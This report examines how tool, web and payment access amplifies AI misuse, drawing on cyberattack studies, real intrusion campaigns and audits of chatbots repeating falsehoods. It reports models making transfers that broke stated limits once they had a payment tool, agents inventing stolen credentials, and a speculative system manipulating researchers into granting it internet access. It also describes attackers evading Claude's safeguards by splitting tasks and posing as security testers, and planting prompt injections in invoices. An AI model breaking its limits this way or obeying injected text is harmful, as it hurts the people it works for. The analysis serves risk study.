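# How access to the web, real-world actions and resources amplifies AI misuse and self-replication risk

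## What access to tools, data and resources means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, read files, run programs, send messages and make payments. Without those connections, a language model only takes in text and returns text. Its answers can mislead people or help them do harm, but someone else has to act on them. An agent's output can lead directly to a deleted database or a bank transfer, so a malicious user, an intruder or a simple error can do more damage. The same connections could also let an AI system set up working copies of itself on other machines, though this risk, called self-replication, is more speculative.

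Agents that can change things as well as look them up have quickly become common. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026 under the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting tools to models. Over that period, tools that alter something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and the sample leans towards software developers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

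### From request to action

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these models after release. The harness, also called "scaffolding", is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out its actions. ChatGPT, for example, is a complete system with a chat window, filters and web access, while GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it.

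Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant whether the firm has paid a timber merchant's October invoice. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. One of them searches the firm's email. The model returns structured text that names the email tool and gives the merchant and the month as search terms. This text has no effect outside the model until the harness reads it and runs the search on the mail server. As Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness adds the messages it finds to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may request another tool, perhaps to open an attachment, or may write its answer.

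An agent is a model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal until it finishes or reaches a limit. The conversation grows with each step, but the model's weights stay the same. Whoever configures the harness therefore decides what the agent can do, and with an open-weight model that can be anyone with the hardware to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly treats an agent's prompts, tools and environment as separate subjects for safety work, alongside the model.

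Permissions are the rules that determine which of the model's requests go through. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from a workshop that the US standards agency held in 2025, sorts them by whether a tool can only read or can also write (change something), and by whether it works in a trusted environment. A research assistant that browses the open web has read-only access to an untrusted environment. A coding agent in a company's own code repository has write access to a trusted environment. An agent that operates an entire computer on the open internet has write access to an untrusted one. Permission can also depend on a person's approval. OpenAI trained Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, to ask its user before sending an email or completing a purchase, according to the company's *Operator System Card* (2025).

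A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which an agent can install, break and delete things without affecting anything outside. The isolation depends on how the sandbox is configured. An open network connection, or a working password stored inside the sandbox, can give the agent a way to reach outside systems.

### The kinds of access

Six kinds of access cover most of what people give to agents. Each comes in wider and narrower forms.

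| Kind of access | Plain example | A narrower form |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | Looking up train times | A short list of approved sites |
| Reading private data | Searching a user's email | One folder of it |
| Publishing and messaging | Posting a forum reply in the user's name | Drafts that a person sends |
| Running code | Running a script that renames 2,000 photographs | The same script in a sandbox with no network |
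| Spending money | Buying a printer cartridge | A card with a $50 limit |
| Using computing power | Renting a graphics processor overnight to sort images | A fixed number of hours on one machine |

Running code and using computing power are easy to confuse. The ability to run code determines which operations an agent can perform, and computing power determines how many it can perform and how fast.

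The kinds of access do not correspond one-to-one with tools. A web browser can read public pages, but if it is logged in to someone's email it can also read private data and send messages, and if it is logged in to a shop it can spend money. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's password, or through code with the right access token. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. An inventory of an agent's access therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach, including by combining tools.

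### Access, capability and inclination

An agent does harm only if it has the means, the skill and some reason to act. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these three conditions. It calls access "available affordances", meaning the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Propensities, or inclinations, are its tendencies to do one thing rather than another. For example, a model that could browse the web competently but has no internet connection lacks access, while one that could write an abusive letter but declines to do so lacks the inclination.

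They also distinguish between contextual and reachable capabilities. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do with its present access. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further access that it is able to obtain. In their example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could get the sum by finding an online calculator. The distinction is important for agents because an agent with a payment card, for example, can buy access that nobody gave it directly.

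Better access improves results even when the model stays the same. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, extra tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. Anthropic attributes an espionage campaign that used its coding agent to a combination of general skill, the ability to run in loops, and tools (account reproduced in Schneier, *AI as Cyberattacker*, 2025). The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists access to tools among the influences on risk. The EU code of practice, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has developers examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

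Some evidence suggests that access to tools can change what a model is inclined to do, so a model that behaves well in conversation may behave worse with tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open-weight models the same requests to transfer money, first as chatbots and then with a working transfer tool in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into smaller ones. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With the tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain requests, and in 85% of those that described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. In one illustration, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it announced and made two transfers of $1,000.

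Both models are far less capable than those of late 2026, and the experiment covers only one task. A chatbot that cannot pay also has an easy reason to decline, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the researchers could learn little from Llama's good conduct in conversation about what it would do with a payment tool.

### Defining amplification

Sharkey and colleagues observe that a system's potential for harm can rise with its access while its absolute capabilities stay constant. That increase can be defined exactly. Let *B* be the access that a model already has, *a* some further access, and *H* the harm that follows over a fixed period. The amplification due to *a* is

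*A*(*a* | *B*) = E[*H* | *B* and *a*] − E[*H* | *B*],

where E stands for the expected value, the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In words, it is the expected harm from the model with the extra access, minus the expected harm from the same model without it.

Both sides of the comparison must start with the same weights, the same safeguards, and the same people who might use or attack the system. Any later reactions to the access count, including losses to thieves attracted by a payment account and changes the tool causes in the model's conduct, as happened with Llama. Amplification can be negative, for instance when a web search lets a model correct a wrong drug dose. Amplification does not include benefits, so a large value does not by itself mean that the access is a bad idea.

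People rarely have numbers for the risk from the same model with and without access. OpenAI came close to this comparison, though without numbers, when it wrote that an agent built on its o3 model brings new risks compared with o3 because it acts in the real world. However, the company had given the agent additional safety training, so the two did not have the same weights. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) recommends a risk assessment for each proposed change in access, such as connecting a system to the internet. Experiments mostly measure a proxy for harm, such as how often a model breaks a rule.

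### A fraud in four steps

Suppose a fraudster wants a wholesaler's customers to pay false invoices. At first the model has no tools. The fraudster supplies the wholesaler's name and an amount, and the model drafts a convincing invoice in seconds. This saves the fraudster some writing, but finding the customers, sending the invoices, answering questions and handling the money take as long as before, so the fraud can reach only as many customers as the fraudster can manage by hand.

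Next, the fraudster breaks into one of the wholesaler's inboxes and gives the model access to it. The model can now work out who owes the firm money, how much they owe, and how the firm words its letters. Because the fake invoices can refer to real debts, they can fool people who are expecting a real bill as well as those who might fall for an invented one. The model can read several years of correspondence in minutes, while a person would need days. The research no longer needs human labour, but a person still has to send every message.

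If the model has an email account, it can send the invoices itself and answer customers who reply. It can keep hundreds of conversations going at any hour, so the fraudster can give one instruction for the whole campaign instead of handling each message. People are still needed to take calls from customers who phone to check, and to handle the money when it arrives.

The last addition is a payment account that the fraudster controls. The agent can move money on as soon as it arrives, perhaps before a bank can stop it, and the fraudster no longer has to handle each transfer. The agent can also extend its own access by paying for more mail accounts or computing power. A person probably still opened the account, since banks check identities.

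These effects can multiply when one kind of access increases the number of attempts and another increases the chance that each succeeds. In a hypothetical case, the fraudster sends 20 invoices a month by hand and one in 200 customers pays, for an average of 0.1 payments a month. Adding only knowledge from the inbox raises the success rate to one in 20, which brings the average to 1 payment. Adding only a mail account allows 400 invoices at the original success rate, which brings it to 2. These separate gains of 0.9 and 1.9 add up to 2.8. With both kinds of access, the agent sends 400 invoices at the higher rate and collects an average of 20 payments, a gain of 19.9.

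The definition includes *B* because the amplification from one kind of access can depend on what other access the model has. The mail account adds 1.9 payments for a model without the inbox and 19 for a model with it. Some kinds of access add nothing until another is present. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to meet hostile instructions when it reads the open web, but can act on them only if it has tools. Other kinds of access add less together than they would separately. A second mail account adds little to the first, and if every customer telephones before paying, 400 invoices may earn no more than 20 would.

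### Three sources of harm

An honest firm might give its bookkeeping agent the same three things: an inbox, a mail account and a payment account. The agent could then make a payment it shouldn't in three ways. A dishonest employee could tell it to pay a false invoice. An outsider could send an invoice containing hidden instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them (indirect prompt injection). Or the agent could be told to clear the overdue bills and pay one that the firm is disputing, though nobody intended harm.

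OpenAI organised its safeguards for Operator in this way, by whether the user, the website or the model was at fault. The third category includes both ordinary mistakes and cases where an agent goes beyond its instructions. When the company ran the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it found 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

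Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call technology "an amplifier of intentions", which fits the case of the dishonest employee. The misdated reminder involved no bad intention, but access still made it worse because the agent could put the wrong date straight into someone's calendar.

The source of the harm also determines which safeguards can work. OpenAI estimates that asking for confirmation before important actions cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. A confirmation may also reveal an outsider's interference if the user reads it carefully. It doesn't stop a malicious user, who will approve the harmful action.

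### A model whose user does everything by hand

Suppose the fraudster has only a chatbot, but pastes the wholesaler's emails into it, copies its replies into a mail program and makes each transfer it recommends. The fraud goes ahead even though the model has no tools. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, this model does have access, because they list monitors "and the people looking at them" among the interfaces that carry a system's output into the world. A cooperative user is therefore one of the model's affordances.

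The baseline *B* therefore includes the user, and a tool's amplification is what it adds over a person doing the same work. A tool that sends one invoice to one customer saves the fraudster a few minutes of typing. The amplification is large when 400 customers write back at all hours, because the fraudster's time would otherwise limit the fraud. It is also large when the user lacks the skill to carry out what the model suggests.

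A person between the agent and the outside world can also act as a check. A bookkeeper who makes each payment by hand may notice that the bank details have changed, which protects the firm against both outsiders and the agent's own errors. But Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable system, connected only to one terminal, could manipulate the researchers using it into giving it internet access.

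Counting the user also changes how to interpret the bank experiment. In the chatbot condition of Yu and colleagues, nobody acted on the model's words, so a forbidden transfer was impossible by design. A better baseline would add a clerk who does whatever the model advises. This makes no difference for Llama 3.1, which never advised breaking the rules. The other model, Mistral 7B, did so in 18% of the requests that required some arithmetic first. With the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 57% of them, so the tool accounts for about 39 of those 57 percentage points. In requests framed as emergencies, the figure was 18% both with and without the tool, so an obedient clerk would have done as much damage as the agent.

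## What tools add for malicious users

Researchers have come closer to measuring amplification directly for computer intrusion than for any other form of misuse. Success is easy to judge because an attacker either gets the data or doesn't. Researchers can also rebuild the same network for every attempt and keep the model fixed while they change the software around it.

### One model, with and without a toolkit

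In June 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic reported a test of whether a toolkit called Incalmo helps language models attack computer networks. They tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, including a replica of the network breached at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. The models had to break into one computer, use it to reach others (called lateral movement) and copy data out. With the toolkit, according to Anthropic, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out any data, a single file.

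*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 40 networks and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. It also removed parts of the toolkit to see which mattered. An attack counted as a success if at least one of five attempts captured an important machine or dataset.

| Set-up | Model | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and an expert's prompt | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
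| Full toolkit | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Full toolkit | Ten models, each tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Toolkit without its high-level tasks | The same ten models | 0 of 10 |
| Toolkit, with a model carrying out every task itself | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Caldera, a conventional attack program | None | 0 of 10 |

Sonnet 4 could reach the network and run commands without Incalmo, so the toolkit added expertise more than access. The model planned in terms of five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs encoding specialists' methods carried them out. Other components recorded what the attack had found and suggested routes to the target. Models with only a command line spent 47% to 90% of their effort on irrelevant tasks and often got the commands wrong on relevant ones. With the toolkit, even the small Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 databases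 in the Equifax replica, where Sonnet 4 had copied one file using only the command line.

Ready-made tools were not enough either. Caldera, which has a library of more than 1,000 actions but no language model, failed on all ten networks that the researchers tried. Its library differs from Incalmo's, so this is only a rough test of Incalmo's toolkit without a model. But it suggests that in 2025 the model and the toolkit were each of little use without the other, much like the fraudster's inbox and mail account. If removing either one makes the attack fail, the success can't be divided into a fixed share for the model and another for the tools.

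The gap between 3 and 37 probably overstates how useful the toolkit is. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind, and that the toolkit would need new tools to threaten real networks. The simulated networks also contained known vulnerabilities and had no defenders.

### What newer models do without the toolkit

Newer models soon had some of the expertise that the toolkit had supplied. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only standard security tools, completed the Equifax attack in two of five trials. It recognised the vulnerable software and wrote the attack code itself, which Incalmo had done for Sonnet 3.5. However, it still made no meaningful progress on five of nine test networks without the toolkit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, commented that models were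 improving at such attacks faster than he had expected.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

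On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much better protected network into which its designers had deliberately put no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents started with a network connection and a computer full of standard security software, and the institute says they then "built or repaired their own tools". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

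The Zero Energy test reversed the Incalmo experiment by keeping the starting equipment the same and changing the model. The success rate rose from zero to 100%. The conditions favoured the attacker, though. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a router configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

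A purpose-built toolkit therefore helps the strongest models less than it helped those of 2025, but they still need a computer, a network connection and computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget brought a similar gain in performance, with no levelling off. So an attacker with more money to spend on computing power can get further with the same model.

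### The espionage campaign of 2025

Laboratory tests leave out the attacker's own staff, plans and mistakes. The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November, saying it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used the agent to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

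The attackers had connected the agent to open-source penetration-testing tools, which security teams use to attack their own systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), attributes the campaign's danger largely to this setup. The group used about 30 catalogued attack techniques, but dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk used at least as many. The group stood out because its harness let the model chain those techniques together and act on the results.

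Human attackers chose the targets. Claude then inspected the targets' systems, picked out the most valuable databases, wrote attack code, collected login details and sorted the stolen data. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers split the work into innocent-looking pieces and pretended to be a security firm running defensive tests. Smith (2025) reports in *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'* that Anthropic estimates the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, making several requests a second at its peak. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that the agent asked for human approval before major decisions and that the operators stepped in only a handful of times.

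Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a stolen secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also reduce the labour saved, because somebody has to check whether a reported password works.

Some security specialists thought the disclosure gave too little evidence. Readers commenting on Schneier's post about the campaign relayed accusations of "marketing hype" and a blogger's complaint that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other organisations could look for on their own networks. One reader replied that the attackers had relied mostly on open-source tools, and wondered whether such traces mattered as much as the speed and scale of the operation. These remarks are second-hand, but the complaint about evidence is fair because outsiders could not check the central figures.

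Anthropic does not seem to have answered these critics directly. It later published the breakdown of the group's techniques, and its September 2026 threat report includes technical indicators for several newer cases. The only source for the 80% to 90% figure is still Anthropic, which sells the model and benefits from a reputation for catching its misuse.

Even if the figure is right, it only measures how the work was divided between people and the agent. A state intelligence service can hire people to scan networks and sort files. Amplification depends on how many of the successful break-ins would have failed with a human team in place of the agent, and nobody outside the group knows that number.

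### What attackers hand over to models

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's requests to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most of the requests concerned preparation for attacks. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

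Over the year, use shifted somewhat towards live operations. Between the first and second halves, requests to develop capabilities fell by 12%, while requests to find accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33% to 56%. The analysts say better detection may explain part of that growth, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

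Technical skill was a poor predictor of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted it no better. The best marker was lateral movement. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. The scores measure how worrying Anthropic finds a case, including how much the model contributed to the requested harm, so someone who asks for hands-on help will tend to score higher whether or not the attack works. The weak correlation shows that unskilled people can now get dangerous help, but not that they do as much damage as experts.

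Attackers who used only the chat window had about the same risk scores as those who used Claude Code. This seems to count against the importance of tools, but 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, so the comparison group is fairly small, and the scores do not measure damage done. Chat users can also copy commands into a terminal by hand, though this would hardly be practical for an attack on 40 victims.

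Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes several with many targets. In one, a lone French-speaking activist went after 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14 of them. AI agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist also used Claude to build a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records, so that others could look up people connected with a political movement.

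The attackers in these cases range from individuals to a suspected Russian intelligence operation:

- A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.
- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a separate theft, agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.
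- The Russian operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Some of these attackers didn't pay for their models. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model. A ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker who steals a key in one break-in can thus use it for the next, while the victim pays for the computing power.

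People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. According to Anthropic, several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. Greater autonomy let attackers hit more victims sooner, but it did not reliably make each break-in worse. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can do but provide little evidence of how many do it.

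### A harness that works with any model

The attack tool ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own, and the operator can plug in Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or others. An anonymous developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and by August criminals and spies were using it. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator names a target and an objective, and ARTEX splits the job among several agents that run existing security tools.

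According to an FBI alert described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family, which show little resistance to requests framed as security testing. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A good harness evidently makes a fairly modest model useful to criminals, though the strongest models now need less help from one. The consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The firm has a commercial interest in cyber defence, but the Incalmo results suggest the same.

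Cheap models also make it harder for a developer to cut off attackers' access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek's model completed much less of it. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, but others had already copied it.

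The reported number of targets can overstate the harm. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that one group used ARTEX in an attack through the software company ConnectWise, trying to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems. Investigators identified at least 162 that it had compromised, or about 7%. The article also reports that another group attacked more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. When each attempt takes few resources, even a low success rate across thousands of targets produces many victims.

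### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

Network scanners, password crackers and libraries of attack code were free to download long before language models could use them. The operators of the 2025 campaign could have got such tools without an AI agent, so the tools belong in the baseline for judging what the agent added. How much an agent adds to that baseline depends on who is using it.

An agent can give novices an ability they lack. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, asked novices and technically trained people to solve a set of hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer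 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

This is strong evidence that a novice can now do more, but weaker evidence about the effect of tools, because the model and the access changed together. Separating the two effects would require a test in which novices type in the 2026 models' commands by hand. People did badly with the earlier chatbots, so some of the gain probably comes from no longer relying on a person who may mistype a command or give up.

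Most of these abilities are new to the attacker but already familiar to security professionals. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. Some attackers found previously unknown flaws with Claude's help, and the activist used one to enter at least four websites. Skilled people were already finding such flaws, so the change is in who can find them and how quickly.

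Until recently, sceptics had a good case that hiring a human expert would cost an attacker less than using AI. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated after the April test of The Last Ones that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, faster and more reliably than Mythos Preview. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a harder network every time for $168, which might buy an hour or two of a specialist's work. AISI did not report how long a human would take on that network, so the costs can only be compared loosely. Bowley's comparison also assumes that the attacker could hire an expert, but a lone activist may not know anyone with the skills who would agree to commit a crime.

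Speed helps skilled attackers too. An intrusion that takes three hours may be over before the victim's staff have met to discuss the first alert. The FBI notes that ARTEX's conspicuous traffic may set off alarms, but that defenders have little time to act on them. Speed helps less where defences respond automatically, but few of the tests included such defences.

The objection is weakest when an attacker has many targets at once. A free scanner still needs people to read its output and decide what to try next. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, adapting one successful method to each. A skilled person could have done the same to any one of them, but attacking all 30 in that time would once have taken a team. Many of the smaller companies would not have been worth the team's wages.

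Defenders can use the same agents, and Incalmo's designers built it to help organisations test their own networks. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attacks leave out this benefit. If a company finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker's agent can't exploit it. Agents increase harm most where nobody looks for flaws and repairs them, and the FBI found ARTEX especially effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old internal services.

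## False information read from the web and spread through it

A computer intrusion either works or fails, but a falsehood does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so it is harder to measure how much access adds to the harm. A model that reads the web can pick up false claims and repeat them to its user, and one that can use accounts can publish them more widely.

### How falsehoods get into an answer

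When someone asks a chatbot about the news, the harness typically adds text from a few search results to the conversation. The model's training doesn't cover events that happened after it ended, so the answer depends on which pages the search returned and how well the model judges them. If one of those pages contains false information, the same search can return it to thousands of other users.

Planted pages work best on topics with few good sources, known as data voids. An invented event is a data void at first, because reliable outlets have no reason to write about it until the story spreads. If a propagandist puts the story on dozens of obscure sites, a search for its details will find little else, and the repetition can look like independent confirmation. An article in Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, reach search results and chatbot answers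 in this way.

AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that in October 2026, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated an unfounded accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. When AFP tested the tools again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, they cited the fact-checks. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when AFP first asked. New reporting does not always solve the problem, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the false claims.

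Some propagandists may now be writing for chatbots more than for people, a tactic called "LLM grooming". The main suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish Kremlin propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found a rate of only 5%. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly where better sources are missing. If that is right, publishing large amounts of propaganda has little effect on chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects, but propagandists can still influence answers by choosing subjects that nobody else has covered.

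### Audits of false claims in the news

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on ten current false claims. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the two changes to web search, because chatbots that used to decline questions about events after their training data ended now searched the web and sometimes relied on propaganda they found there.

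The table also includes results from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Correct answers therefore also became more common. Between the two Augusts, refusals fell by 31 points, while false answers rose by 17 and correct ones by 14. Whether users were worse off depends on what they did before when the model refused. Those who gave up never saw the falsehood, but those who turned to a search engine may have found the same planted pages.

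Web search is probably not the whole explanation, since the companies also changed their models during the year. Perplexity, which had searched the web from the start, repeated none of the claims in August 2024 and 46% of them a year later (Euronews, 2025). Claude's rate in August 2025 was 10%, so some products handled the same false information on the web much better than others.

The results also fluctuate. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as it rose over the whole year. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a few especially well-planted stories can move the average. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% across eleven chatbots in January 2026. A newer edition covers May 2026, but readers must register with NewsGuard to see its results.

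NewsGuard's figures don't show how people would have fared without a chatbot. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) by putting 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access and to the largest search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

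The chatbots, which could read the web, debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time on average. They failed less often than the search engines, even though a page of search results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context.

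The accuracy of a chatbot's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six chatbots tested on emerging news showed "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". This is a problem for people who have already heard a rumour, because they are likely to include it in their question.

### Wrong dates for voters

Voting rules are a harder test in one respect, because a small error can make someone lose their vote. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a collection of 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about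 how to vote were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could lead someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. In an example from NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Claude gave a voter in Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

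Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Other audits produced different numbers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation in London, found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could seriously mislead voters. AFP reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions. The comparable figure in Gardner's release is 5.1%, though it counts only clear errors. The gap probably reflects the questions and the strictness of the graders as much as the chatbots.

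All of these errors can occur without anyone spreading propaganda. A county website that still shows the dates of the last election can mislead a model, and a model can also misread a correct page. To find out how much web access contributes, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search switched off. Switching it off might only replace wrong answers with missing ones. In Spanish, the tools failed to answer 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% in English.

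Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it matters what voters would do without chatbots, since few will spend hours researching in a clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

Political campaigns have noticed that voters consult chatbots. NPR reports that campaigns and political influence operations now write material specifically so that chatbots will repeat it. Much of that material may be true, but a chatbot's answer about a candidate can then depend on who made the most effort to shape it. Shaping answers this way differs from indirect prompt injection, an attack that takes control of an agent.

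### What changes when a system can publish

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. These operations used to need many people to write posts and run accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine that used Claude. Governments, state media, commercial firms, political operators and an exiled opposition movement ran them.

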